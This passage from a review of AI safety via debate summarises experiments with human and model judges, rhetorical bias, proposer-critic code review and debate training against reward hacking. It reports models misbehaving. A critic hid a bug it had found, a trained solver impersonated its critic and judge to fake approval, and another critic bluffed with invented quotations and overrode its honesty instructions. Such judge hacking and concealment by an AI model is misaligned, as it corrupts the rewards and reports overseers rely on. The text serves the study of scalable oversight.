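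The researchers also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. Another 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, partly because final accuracy was nearly the same as when people answered the question they had seen debated. However, 58.4% was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction). The 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds of debate session runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data don't establish that anything transferred and are compatible with a large loss of accuracy on related questions.

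### Do several judges do better than one?

People were most accurate when their verdicts were combined. The researchers used judgments from three of their experiments to form 72 groups of three people who had seen the same debate. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant (p = .028).

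Voting itself accounts for only a small part of these increases. Individuals in the three experiments were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If three judges each have probability p of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If each judge is right with probability p = 0.59, a majority vote of three independent judges is right 63% of the time, close to what the groups achieved. For p = 0.88, the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' human judges, the figure is 96%, which helps explain why voting raised their accuracy so much. For p = 0.45 it is only 43%. A majority vote makes the result worse when judges are usually wrong, so debate has to bring individual accuracy above 50% before voting can help.

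Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47 out of 72, too small a difference to show that it beats a simple majority. The researchers formed these groups after collecting the data, so nobody took part in a vote.

Discussion didn't clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, people discussed the question with two AI models, and accuracy rose by three points, which could be chance.

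Panels of three identical Claude Sonnet 4 judges tended to conform. A judge in the minority changed its verdict during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring these panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed several models, each with a different demographic persona, although the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the personas caused the improvement.

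### Model judges that already know the answer

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no particular beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
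| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The paper's title says that weaker AI models don't correct their judgments, but all the larger models ended up far more accurate than the people did. They had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had little room to improve. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as it does when a story is hidden from the judge. That doesn't explain why Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell to the level of guessing, since it had more room to improve than the others.

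To create room for improvement, the researchers instructed the larger models to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. Debate then improved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, with no significant change for the other three. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave good reasons. A model that didn't change its verdict may only have been following the first instruction.

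Rahman and colleagues got more accurate judgments from GPT-4o when they gave it personas based on their human judges' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. With a persona, GPT-4o was 78.5% accurate after debates in which the debaters knew these details and 77.3% accurate when they didn't. Without one, it was 69.8% accurate, and people were 70.1% accurate. The debaters were also GPT-4o, so these figures don't show how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

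### Rhetoric that breaks no rules

The physics debates suggested that a debater can mislead without inventing anything. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories whose solutions they knew. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story and were told not to invent facts or use outside evidence. Each set the scene, made an argument and gave a rebuttal.

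The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques. Anchoring is meant to fix the judge's view with whatever comes first. Verbosity relies on people mistaking length for quality. The other two were logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two explanations, and professional-sounding jargon. They applied each technique equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. This produced 64 altered debates, alongside the 4 originals.

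Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is half the difference between a judge's chance of choosing a side when that side uses a technique and when its opponent does. In an otherwise even contest, a debater would win about 59% of the time when using a technique and 41% of the time when the opponent used one.

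The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant by itself, and the data don't show whether some techniques work better than others. The verbose debates also contained an extra supporting reason, so they differed in more than length.

The researchers tested each altered debate on six AI models before showing it to people. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. People therefore saw only debates that had already moved a model in that direction, so the overall effect might be smaller for ordinary uses of the same techniques.

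The opponent also had no chance to respond to the technique. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the other side's rebuttal still answered the original argument. A live opponent could have pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon. The experiment shows that rhetoric can sway people who hear both sides, but it doesn't test whether an opponent can undo the effect.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a technique, and they chose that side less often than other participants did (48% against 63%). Recognising a technique may protect people from it, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

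Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But that debater always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could also arise if the first pair of mysteries was easier to solve.

### Helping judges while rewarding rhetoric

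These findings are compatible with debate improving judgments on average. Suppose judges are right 50% of the time before a debate and 60% of the time after a plain debate between two equally skilled sides. Suppose also that a rhetorical technique raises its user's chance of winning by nine percentage points, and that the effects cancel if both sides use it. Judges' accuracy would then be as follows.

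| | False side argues plainly | False side uses rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| True side argues plainly | 60% | 51% |
| True side uses rhetoric | 69% | 60% |

Judges are as accurate when both sides use rhetoric as when neither does, and ten points more accurate than without a debate. But each side wins more often by using rhetoric, whatever the other side does. Training that rewards wins would therefore teach both debaters to use it, even though the side arguing for the truth usually wins. A debater assigned an answer can't switch to the true one, so it can improve its chances only through better evidence or better rhetoric.

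Liu and colleagues never let both sides use a technique in the same debate, so it is an assumption that the effects would cancel. They would not cancel if rhetoric helped the false side more, or if it drew judges' attention away from the evidence. Attention may matter. Of the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may just have been more careful readers, but it would be easy to test a protocol that asks judges to weigh the evidence for each side before deciding.

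## Does debate help a judge assess code and solutions that a model wrote?

When a model writes a program, the judge can read both the task and the program, so debaters have no hidden story to quote. The judge also has only one program to assess, so they don't start out knowing that one of two answers is wrong, as they would in a two-option question.

Researchers usually study this case with proposer-critic debate, in which one model writes an answer and another assesses or attacks it for a judge. The critic can help only if it notices something the judge would have missed. Kenton and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that debate helps here, since it did little for judges who could already see the whole question.

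### Early model critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find faults in short summaries, such as a description of a story's setting. People asked to list every flaw they could find in a summary found about 50% more when they were shown eight of the model's criticisms than when they worked alone.

Some of those extra flaws might not have been real. To check, the researchers had writers plant a subtle flaw in some summaries and record what it was. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for readers working alone, so the help barely lowered the quality of the criticisms. However, the researchers made the model criticise every summary, even a perfect one, so anyone using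 it needed a separate estimate of whether a summary had a flaw at all.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained on people's ratings of its criticisms. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew where the bugs were. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time.

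CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Its longer reviews included more real bugs, but also more imaginary ones and trivial complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Both studies used models that developers replaced long ago. They measured how many flaws a review found, but not how often a weaker judge reached the right verdict on the whole answer, which matters more if the verdict will be used as a training reward.

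### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is a copy of the same model, examines it and declares whether it agrees. The two then write two rounds of speeches, both writing at the same time in each round, and neither may change sides. A weaker model from the same family reads everything and judges whether the solution is correct.

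The main comparison is with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Nobody has to argue for an assigned answer, so the usual objection that the consultant lies half the time doesn't apply.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must produce the exact output grid for a new input.

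The proposers could solve 60% to 74% of these tasks, so accuracy would flatter a judge that approved everything. The researchers instead report *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles each verdict. For one verdict, say "incorrect",

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m),

where h is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, f is the number of times it gave it wrongly, and m is the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect".

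If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves all 100 is 75% accurate, but its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 (the average of the two) is 0.43. A judge that approves 70 of the 75 right solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones is 85% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.78.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Macro-F1 with open consultancy | Macro-F1 with debate | Gain in points (95% interval) |
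|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.91 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

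Debate helped greatly in three pairings and made no detectable difference in two. The gains in those three were much larger than those Kenton and colleagues found on tasks without a hidden text, though the models, tasks and measures differed.

Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing how often judges approved wrong solutions. The published counts imply that Qwen3.5-35B approved about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate, while the number of correct programs it rejected was almost the same in both cases. Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong solution the worse error for training, because rewarding a bad answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

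When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the solution to a puzzle, 21.0% of its verdicts were wrongful rejections and 16.0% were wrongful approvals. The consultant's explanation cut wrongful rejections to 2.5% but raised wrongful approvals to 27.7%. This resembles Cai and colleagues' finding that any plausible explanation makes judges more willing to accept an answer. With a critic in the exchange, wrongful approvals fell to 18.5% and wrongful rejections to 0.8%.

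Giving the judge more to read doesn't alone explain the gain. On the programming tasks, the researchers tried two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. This made no clear difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Every proposer in the study was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including those in the two pairings where debate failed. So that advantage can't explain why debate failed in only those two pairings. Elasky and colleagues propose two other conditions for a critic to help.

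- **The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does alone.** The researchers compare the critic's macro-F1 when it agrees or disagrees with a solution to the judge's macro-F1 when it sees only the solution. The critic was clearly ahead in the three successful pairings. The gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.
- **The judge must check what the critic says.** In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 78% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The other two judges did less checking once a critic had spoken. The rate for gpt-oss-20B was 82% after consultancy and 31% after debate, and for Qwen3-4B it was 67% and 53%. These judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

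The evidence for the critic's advantage is fairly good. In a further test, the researchers kept the code debates by the larger Qwen model (122B) but replaced the 35B judge with that same model. Judging from the solution alone, the 122B model had a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the 35B judge. The score after debate rose only from 0.83 to 0.84 with the stronger judge, and debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

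The evidence about checking is weaker. Claude Opus labelled the judges' behaviour from transcripts, and no person has yet verified the labels. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show what happens when a judge ignores a good critic or carefully checks a bad one.

Debate seems to raise the judge to about the critic's level and not much further. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within roughly three points of the critic's. A supervisor who trusted the critic could get nearly the same result by using the critic's opinion directly. The judge is useful when the critic might be wrong or dishonest, but only if the judge is able to overrule it.

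A revised version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's post about this work, expresses less confidence than the preprint that judges could do so. It concludes that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution independently. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, h / (h + m) in the notation above, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that drop may be because the problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too.

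### A bug found and a bug missed

In one programming problem, the program receives two numbers, n and s. It must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if that is impossible. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which comes from a star, where all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size n, and the other n − 1 subtrees have size 1.

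The proposer's program printed "No" for small targets only if the target s was less than the number of nodes n, but it should have done so whenever s was less than 2n − 1. With three nodes and a target of 3, the program built a star whose subtree sizes add up to 5, when it should have printed "No".

When the judge saw only the solution, it traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, marked them correct and approved the program. After a debate, it tested n = 3 and s = 3, found that the program gave the wrong total and rejected it. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the critic had pointed to the 2n − 1 bound and given a failing case.

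The full transcript in the preprint shows that the critic had declared the program free of bugs. Its speech then included several paragraphs of working that it apparently meant to keep private. In them, it derived the 2n − 1 bound, noticed that the program would fail on n = 2 and s = 2, recalled that its instructions forbade it to change position, and decided to defend the program anyway. The judge worked out the n = 3 test itself, ruled against both debaters and wrote that the critic had missed the bug.

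The debate probably helped, because the critic's leaked doubts were about the line that was wrong. But the critic's verdict was wrong, and a critic that hid its reasoning might have helped the proposer instead. The rule against changing sides also made things worse here by giving the critic an incentive to hide a bug it had found.

In the preprint's example of a successful puzzle debate, the critic similarly noticed that the proposed grid contained a second copy of the input, but decided that this might be acceptable and accepted the grid, which had 165 wrong cells. The judge checked the abandoned objection against all five worked examples and rejected the grid. In both cases, the critic's reasoning helped the judge even though the critic's conclusion was wrong.

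In the preprint's main example of failure, the judge ignored the critic's correct objection that the program fails for n = 0. The program sets m to 1, doubles it until it is at least n, and prints 4m. Elasky and colleagues say that this is correct for every n from 1 upwards. For n = 0, the loop never runs, so the program prints 4 instead of 1. The critic wrongly said that it would print 0.

The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table of checks. In the row for n = 0, it wrote that the program has a special case that prints 1. The program has no such case, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence. The judge could have settled the dispute by tracing the program for n = 0, which takes only a moment.

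### Replies made no difference

The researchers also ran a shorter format without speeches, in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's initial assessment. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in the shorter format as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, and the macro-F1 scores did not differ significantly. For the larger Qwen pairing, the shorter format used about half as much text and cost about a third as much.

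Replies changed 132 of the 988 verdicts given by one judge, Qwen3-4B, and 104 of those changes were from rejection to approval. The judge's macro-F1 did not improve.

Arnesen and colleagues also found little benefit from replies in debates about hidden stories, so two very different experiments had similar results. Elasky and colleagues limit their claim to verdicts from models not trained to debate. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* leaves open whether replies are useless or current models haven't learned to use them.

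### An audit before use

Debate failed in two of five pairings, so Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone uses debate to assign rewards. The supervisor takes a small sample of the intended tasks whose correct verdicts are known. The critic and the judge classify the solutions separately, and the supervisor compares their macro-F1 scores. If the critic scores higher, the supervisor runs some short debates and reads the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only paraphrases them. If either check fails, more debate rounds are unlikely to help.

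The researchers also suggest rewarding critics for objections that a judge can test, such as a specific input that makes a program fail. Before giving a verdict, judges could be required to name the check that would best distinguish the proposer's account from the critic's.

The audit is easy for programs, because anyone can run them against tests. But it requires some ground truth, which is hardest to get for the tasks that most need debate. A supervisor could instead audit a similar task with known answers, but would have to assume that the critic's advantage carries over to the original task.

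### How much depends on the prompt?

The judge's original instructions for the code tasks told it to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the program itself. Under these instructions, the judge sometimes invented bugs. In one case, both debaters correctly described a program that passed all its tests, but the judge rejected it for an error that a line in the program prevented.

Elasky and colleagues therefore deleted the sceptical instructions and reran the verdicts for the larger Qwen pairing. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 with consultancy and stayed at about 0.84 with debate. Debate's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which they treat as the more reliable figure for this pairing. About half of the original gain had come from instructions that put consultancy at a disadvantage. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger 122B judge, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer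 statistically significant.

The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all formats, partly because that judge then often failed to write its verdict in the required form. Debate still gave gpt-oss-20B no gain over consultancy. The researchers did not rerun the puzzle pairings, so it is unclear how much of those 14 and 15.7 points would remain with a different prompt.

The five pairings have other limits. All the puzzle results come from the most capable models and all the code results from weaker ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of the task from that of capability. A reader of the post also pointed out that every critic came from the same model family as its judge. Such models may understand each other unusually well, which would help debate, but they may also overlook the same errors. The team thought the second effect was more likely to matter and planned to test critics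 and judges from different families.

### Does macro-F1 favour debate?

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1 as a measure because a judge can score higher by balancing its verdicts, even if they are random. Suppose half of all solutions are right. A judge that approves half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one that approves 90% at random has a macro-F1 of 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so debate could have scored higher without helping judges tell right solutions from wrong ones.

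The team's reply is convincing. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge approved 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges that approved at those rates by chance would have scored 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, against an actual difference of 14. The team also recalculated the results with Youden's J,

J = (share of right solutions approved) + (share of wrong solutions rejected) − 1,

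which is zero for a judge that guesses, however often it approves. Debate's advantage remained significant wherever the team had claimed one.

The reply also gave the accuracy figures the commenter had asked for. Accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Claude Opus. These gains are smaller than the macro-F1 figures might suggest.

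### Adding mathematics

The June 2026 revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?* added three sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the macro-F1 scores from that version.

| Judge | Solution only | Solution and critic's assessment | Open consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

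The team counts the results for the first two judges as successes for debate, because both judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 2.5 and 5.0 points. The gain for Qwen3-4B could be due to chance.

But consultancy is a poor baseline here, because all three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after only reading it. Compared with reading the solution alone, debate helped only Qwen3.5-35B, made almost no difference to gpt-oss-20B, and lowered Qwen3-4B's score. The code and puzzle results don't have this problem, because the three judges that benefited from debate there also did far better with it than with the solution alone.

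The team at first left out mathematics because models often reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning, even on olympiad problems too recent for them to have memorised. If the ground truth depends only on the final answer, a critic who correctly attacks the reasoning can be counted as wrong.

The same team had already blamed faulty labels for the results of an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of coding tasks. Judges approved 90% of solutions labelled wrong after debate and 30% when they saw only the solution. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the test required nine, so it failed programs that followed the instructions. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks and found nine of ten bugs that users had reported, which makes the team's explanation plausible.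 The main experiments use other tasks, so they don't test it.

### A critic that is free to agree

The same commenter also thought the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Unlike a debater in the 2018 proposal, the critic here can endorse the solution, and then nobody argues against it. The commenter wanted to know whether debate works when the debaters are opponents, since that is the case that matters for supervising models that may not be honest.

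The team agreed that its format isn't adversarial and described it as collaborative. Zachary Kenton, who led the earlier study of weak judges, had suggested letting the critic choose its side, to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible. The team also said that in training, if the proposer and critic disagree, one would gain and the other would lose. If they agree, neither would gain, and both would lose if they are wrong.

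Letting the critic agree clearly helps, because a critic that must object to everything will invent faults in good work. Critics in these experiments objected to a correct solution in at most 1.7% of puzzles, but in 3.0% to 10.7% of programming tasks. A false account of what a program does is easier to make plausible than a false rule that must fit several worked examples. In one debate, the critic left out a step while tracing a correct program, then repeated the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the error.

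The disadvantage is that the critic often agrees with wrong solutions. The published counts imply that Claude Opus 4.6, as critic, endorsed about half of the wrong puzzle solutions that another copy of it had written. A critic required to attack every solution would at least have given the judge a case against those. These critics weren't trained to win debates, so they probably agreed because they missed the same errors as the copies that wrote the solutions. The team wants to train debaters under both collaborative and adversarial rules to see how well each set works when debaters can gain by misleading the judge.

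## What happens when models are trained to win?

The critics in the code and puzzle experiments had not been trained to win, so their training did little to encourage them to mislead the judge. But the 2018 proposal was to train debaters by rewarding them for winning. A judge who does well on today's transcripts may do badly on transcripts from debaters trained this way.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a judge approves 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but 95% of wrong solutions that contain a note claiming an expert has checked them. If one wrong solution in a hundred has such a note, the judge approves 30.65% of wrong solutions, so a test on finished transcripts would barely reveal the problem. But a wrong solution with the note gets a higher reward on average (0.95) than a right one without it (0.90). Training therefore makes the note more common, until the judge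 approves nearly every wrong solution.

A model trained to win may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, for example by falsely claiming that an expert checked its answer. This is called judge hacking, a form of reward hacking. In a debate, the opponent could tell the judge that no expert checked the answer. But training also teaches the opponent to exploit the judge, so debate could either reduce judge hacking or increase it. Arnesen and colleagues found that self-play training slightly improved a judge's accuracy on questions about stories the judge couldn't read, but their debaters argued for assigned answers and could quote the text.

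### A mathematics game for two players

Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses a model's verdicts as the reward.

One model plays both sides. As Alice, it writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and as Bob, it critiques that solution. A judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. The debating model started as a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train further. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The debating model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

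The judge votes eight times on each debate, and each debater's reward is their share of the votes. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers compared this with two other kinds of training. In one, there is no Bob and the judge reads only Alice's solution. In the other, software compares Alice's final answer with the known one and rewards her only if they match. These verified rewards give a rough upper limit for the other two kinds of training, in which the researchers used the known answers only for measurement.

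Training without Bob is a form of open consultancy because Alice chooses her own answer and argues for it. The comparison therefore comes close to the test Roger wanted, but it uses mathematics instead of QuALITY.

### Measuring the judge

To see whether the judge was getting worse, the researchers used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). Let TP be the number of right solutions the judge approves, FN the right ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it approves and TN the wrong ones it rejects. Then

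MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge who guesses scores about 0, and one who is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.61. If Alice then learns to persuade the judge whether or not her solution is right, it might approve 68 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.95, but the MCC falls to 0.15. The researchers treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

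Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the accuracy of Alice's answers peaked and then declined. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Verified rewards | 77.3% |

The researchers report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's word and training on the known answers. Using unrounded accuracies, this is

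(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The percentage sounds more impressive than the two-point difference it represents. It is also imprecise, because the upper limit comes from a single training run. If the true limit were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the share would be about 66%. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but says this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

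The researchers care more about what happens after accuracy peaks. A developer would need the right answers to know when to stop training at the 72.6% peak. If accuracy stays near its peak, the timing matters less.

For stability, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. She therefore had less practice at exploiting the judge after the same number of steps. This slower training may explain some of the delay in hacking, but it can't easily explain the higher peak. A run without Bob at the lower rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

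### Alice's imaginary judge

When Alice trained without her opponent, Bob, she learned to write comments in his voice or the judge's. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%.

In one published example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. In how many different orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain and that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, giving 2⁷ = 128 orders.

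But letter 9 might have been typed before lunch, or might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, not just one, and summing over every choice of letters gives 704. Alice's solution also includes made-up responses in which Bob finds no flaws and the judge calls the logic clean, followed by "Easy win." The real judge restated her steps one by one and approved the answer.

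Alice also learned to use authoritative language and to declare some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge received no training.

When Alice trained on verified rewards, she earned much more on the training problems than on held-back ones, but the gap was much smaller when she trained against the judge. This may be because a trick like impersonation works on any problem, while a mathematical method works on only some. Learning to convince a judge seems to carry over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does, so training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could change a model's behaviour on many others.

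### Real flaws and quibbles

When Bob took part, Alice stopped impersonating people but still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. In one debate, Alice found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach its boundary value. Bob pointed out that at this value a cubic equation has only one real solution, while the problem requires three positive ones. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against Alice.

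Bob also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority. When Bob raised a confused objection to a correct solution to a geometric sequence problem, the judge checked each step and rejected the objection.

Bob's default instructions were to be an honest broker, confirm correct solutions, and never mislead the judge. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Instructions to make the strongest case against Alice produced the same behaviour. His reward for defeating her had overridden the prompt.

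The same thing happened, with a more reassuring result, when the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. At first she obeyed, and in some solutions wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. During training she learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a goal learned in training.

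### Invented quotes with a weaker judge

The standard judge could solve many of the problems itself. To see what would happen if it depended more on the debaters, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words.

Bob then learned to bluff, often by making up direct quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, with bold type and capital letters for emphasis. This easily swayed the judge, even though it had both the problem and the solution and could have checked Bob's claims just by looking at them. The quote-checking software from the QuALITY experiments could also have caught the made-up quotations, but not a false claim about what a step proves.

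Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique helped when the judge was weak. The judge's MCC held up best with a solution, critique and rebuttal, less well without the rebuttal, and worst with only Alice's solution. Alice's answers were also most accurate with all three and least accurate without Bob. With the rebuttal, she was nearly as accurate under the weak judge as she had been under the standard judge without one. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

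Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies either, but their debaters hadn't learned to bluff. Replies may help little until the critic starts making things up. The rebuttals weren't very instructive. Alice also began using bold type and capitals, and accused Bob of misconduct. The judge still seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics.

### Why Bob needed a word limit

All these results come from debates in which Bob had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and lost reward for exceeding it. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. According to the team's post about the work, accuracy collapsed.

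Bob has an advantage because he can tailor his attack to a solution he has already read, while Alice has to prepare for any attack. The team doesn't mind this in itself, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they could tolerate a Bob who lies. But if the judge sides with Bob whether or not Alice is right, her reward no longer distinguishes better solutions from worse ones.

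With the limit, peak accuracy was similar at all three lengths, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The limit applies only to what the judge sees, so Bob can still reason privately at any length. But he may not have room to explain a subtle error, especially to a judge who couldn't have found it alone. This is likely to matter more on harder tasks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

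In a separate experiment, the researchers froze Alice and used the correct answers to train Bob. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So a critic can recognize a wrong solution without being able to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge rarely changes its verdict or its votes are too noisy to learn from.

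### When the critic hacks the judge and accuracy still rises

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 and got a more worrying result. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. In the shorter of two debate formats, a critic attacked a proposed solution once. The longer format added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

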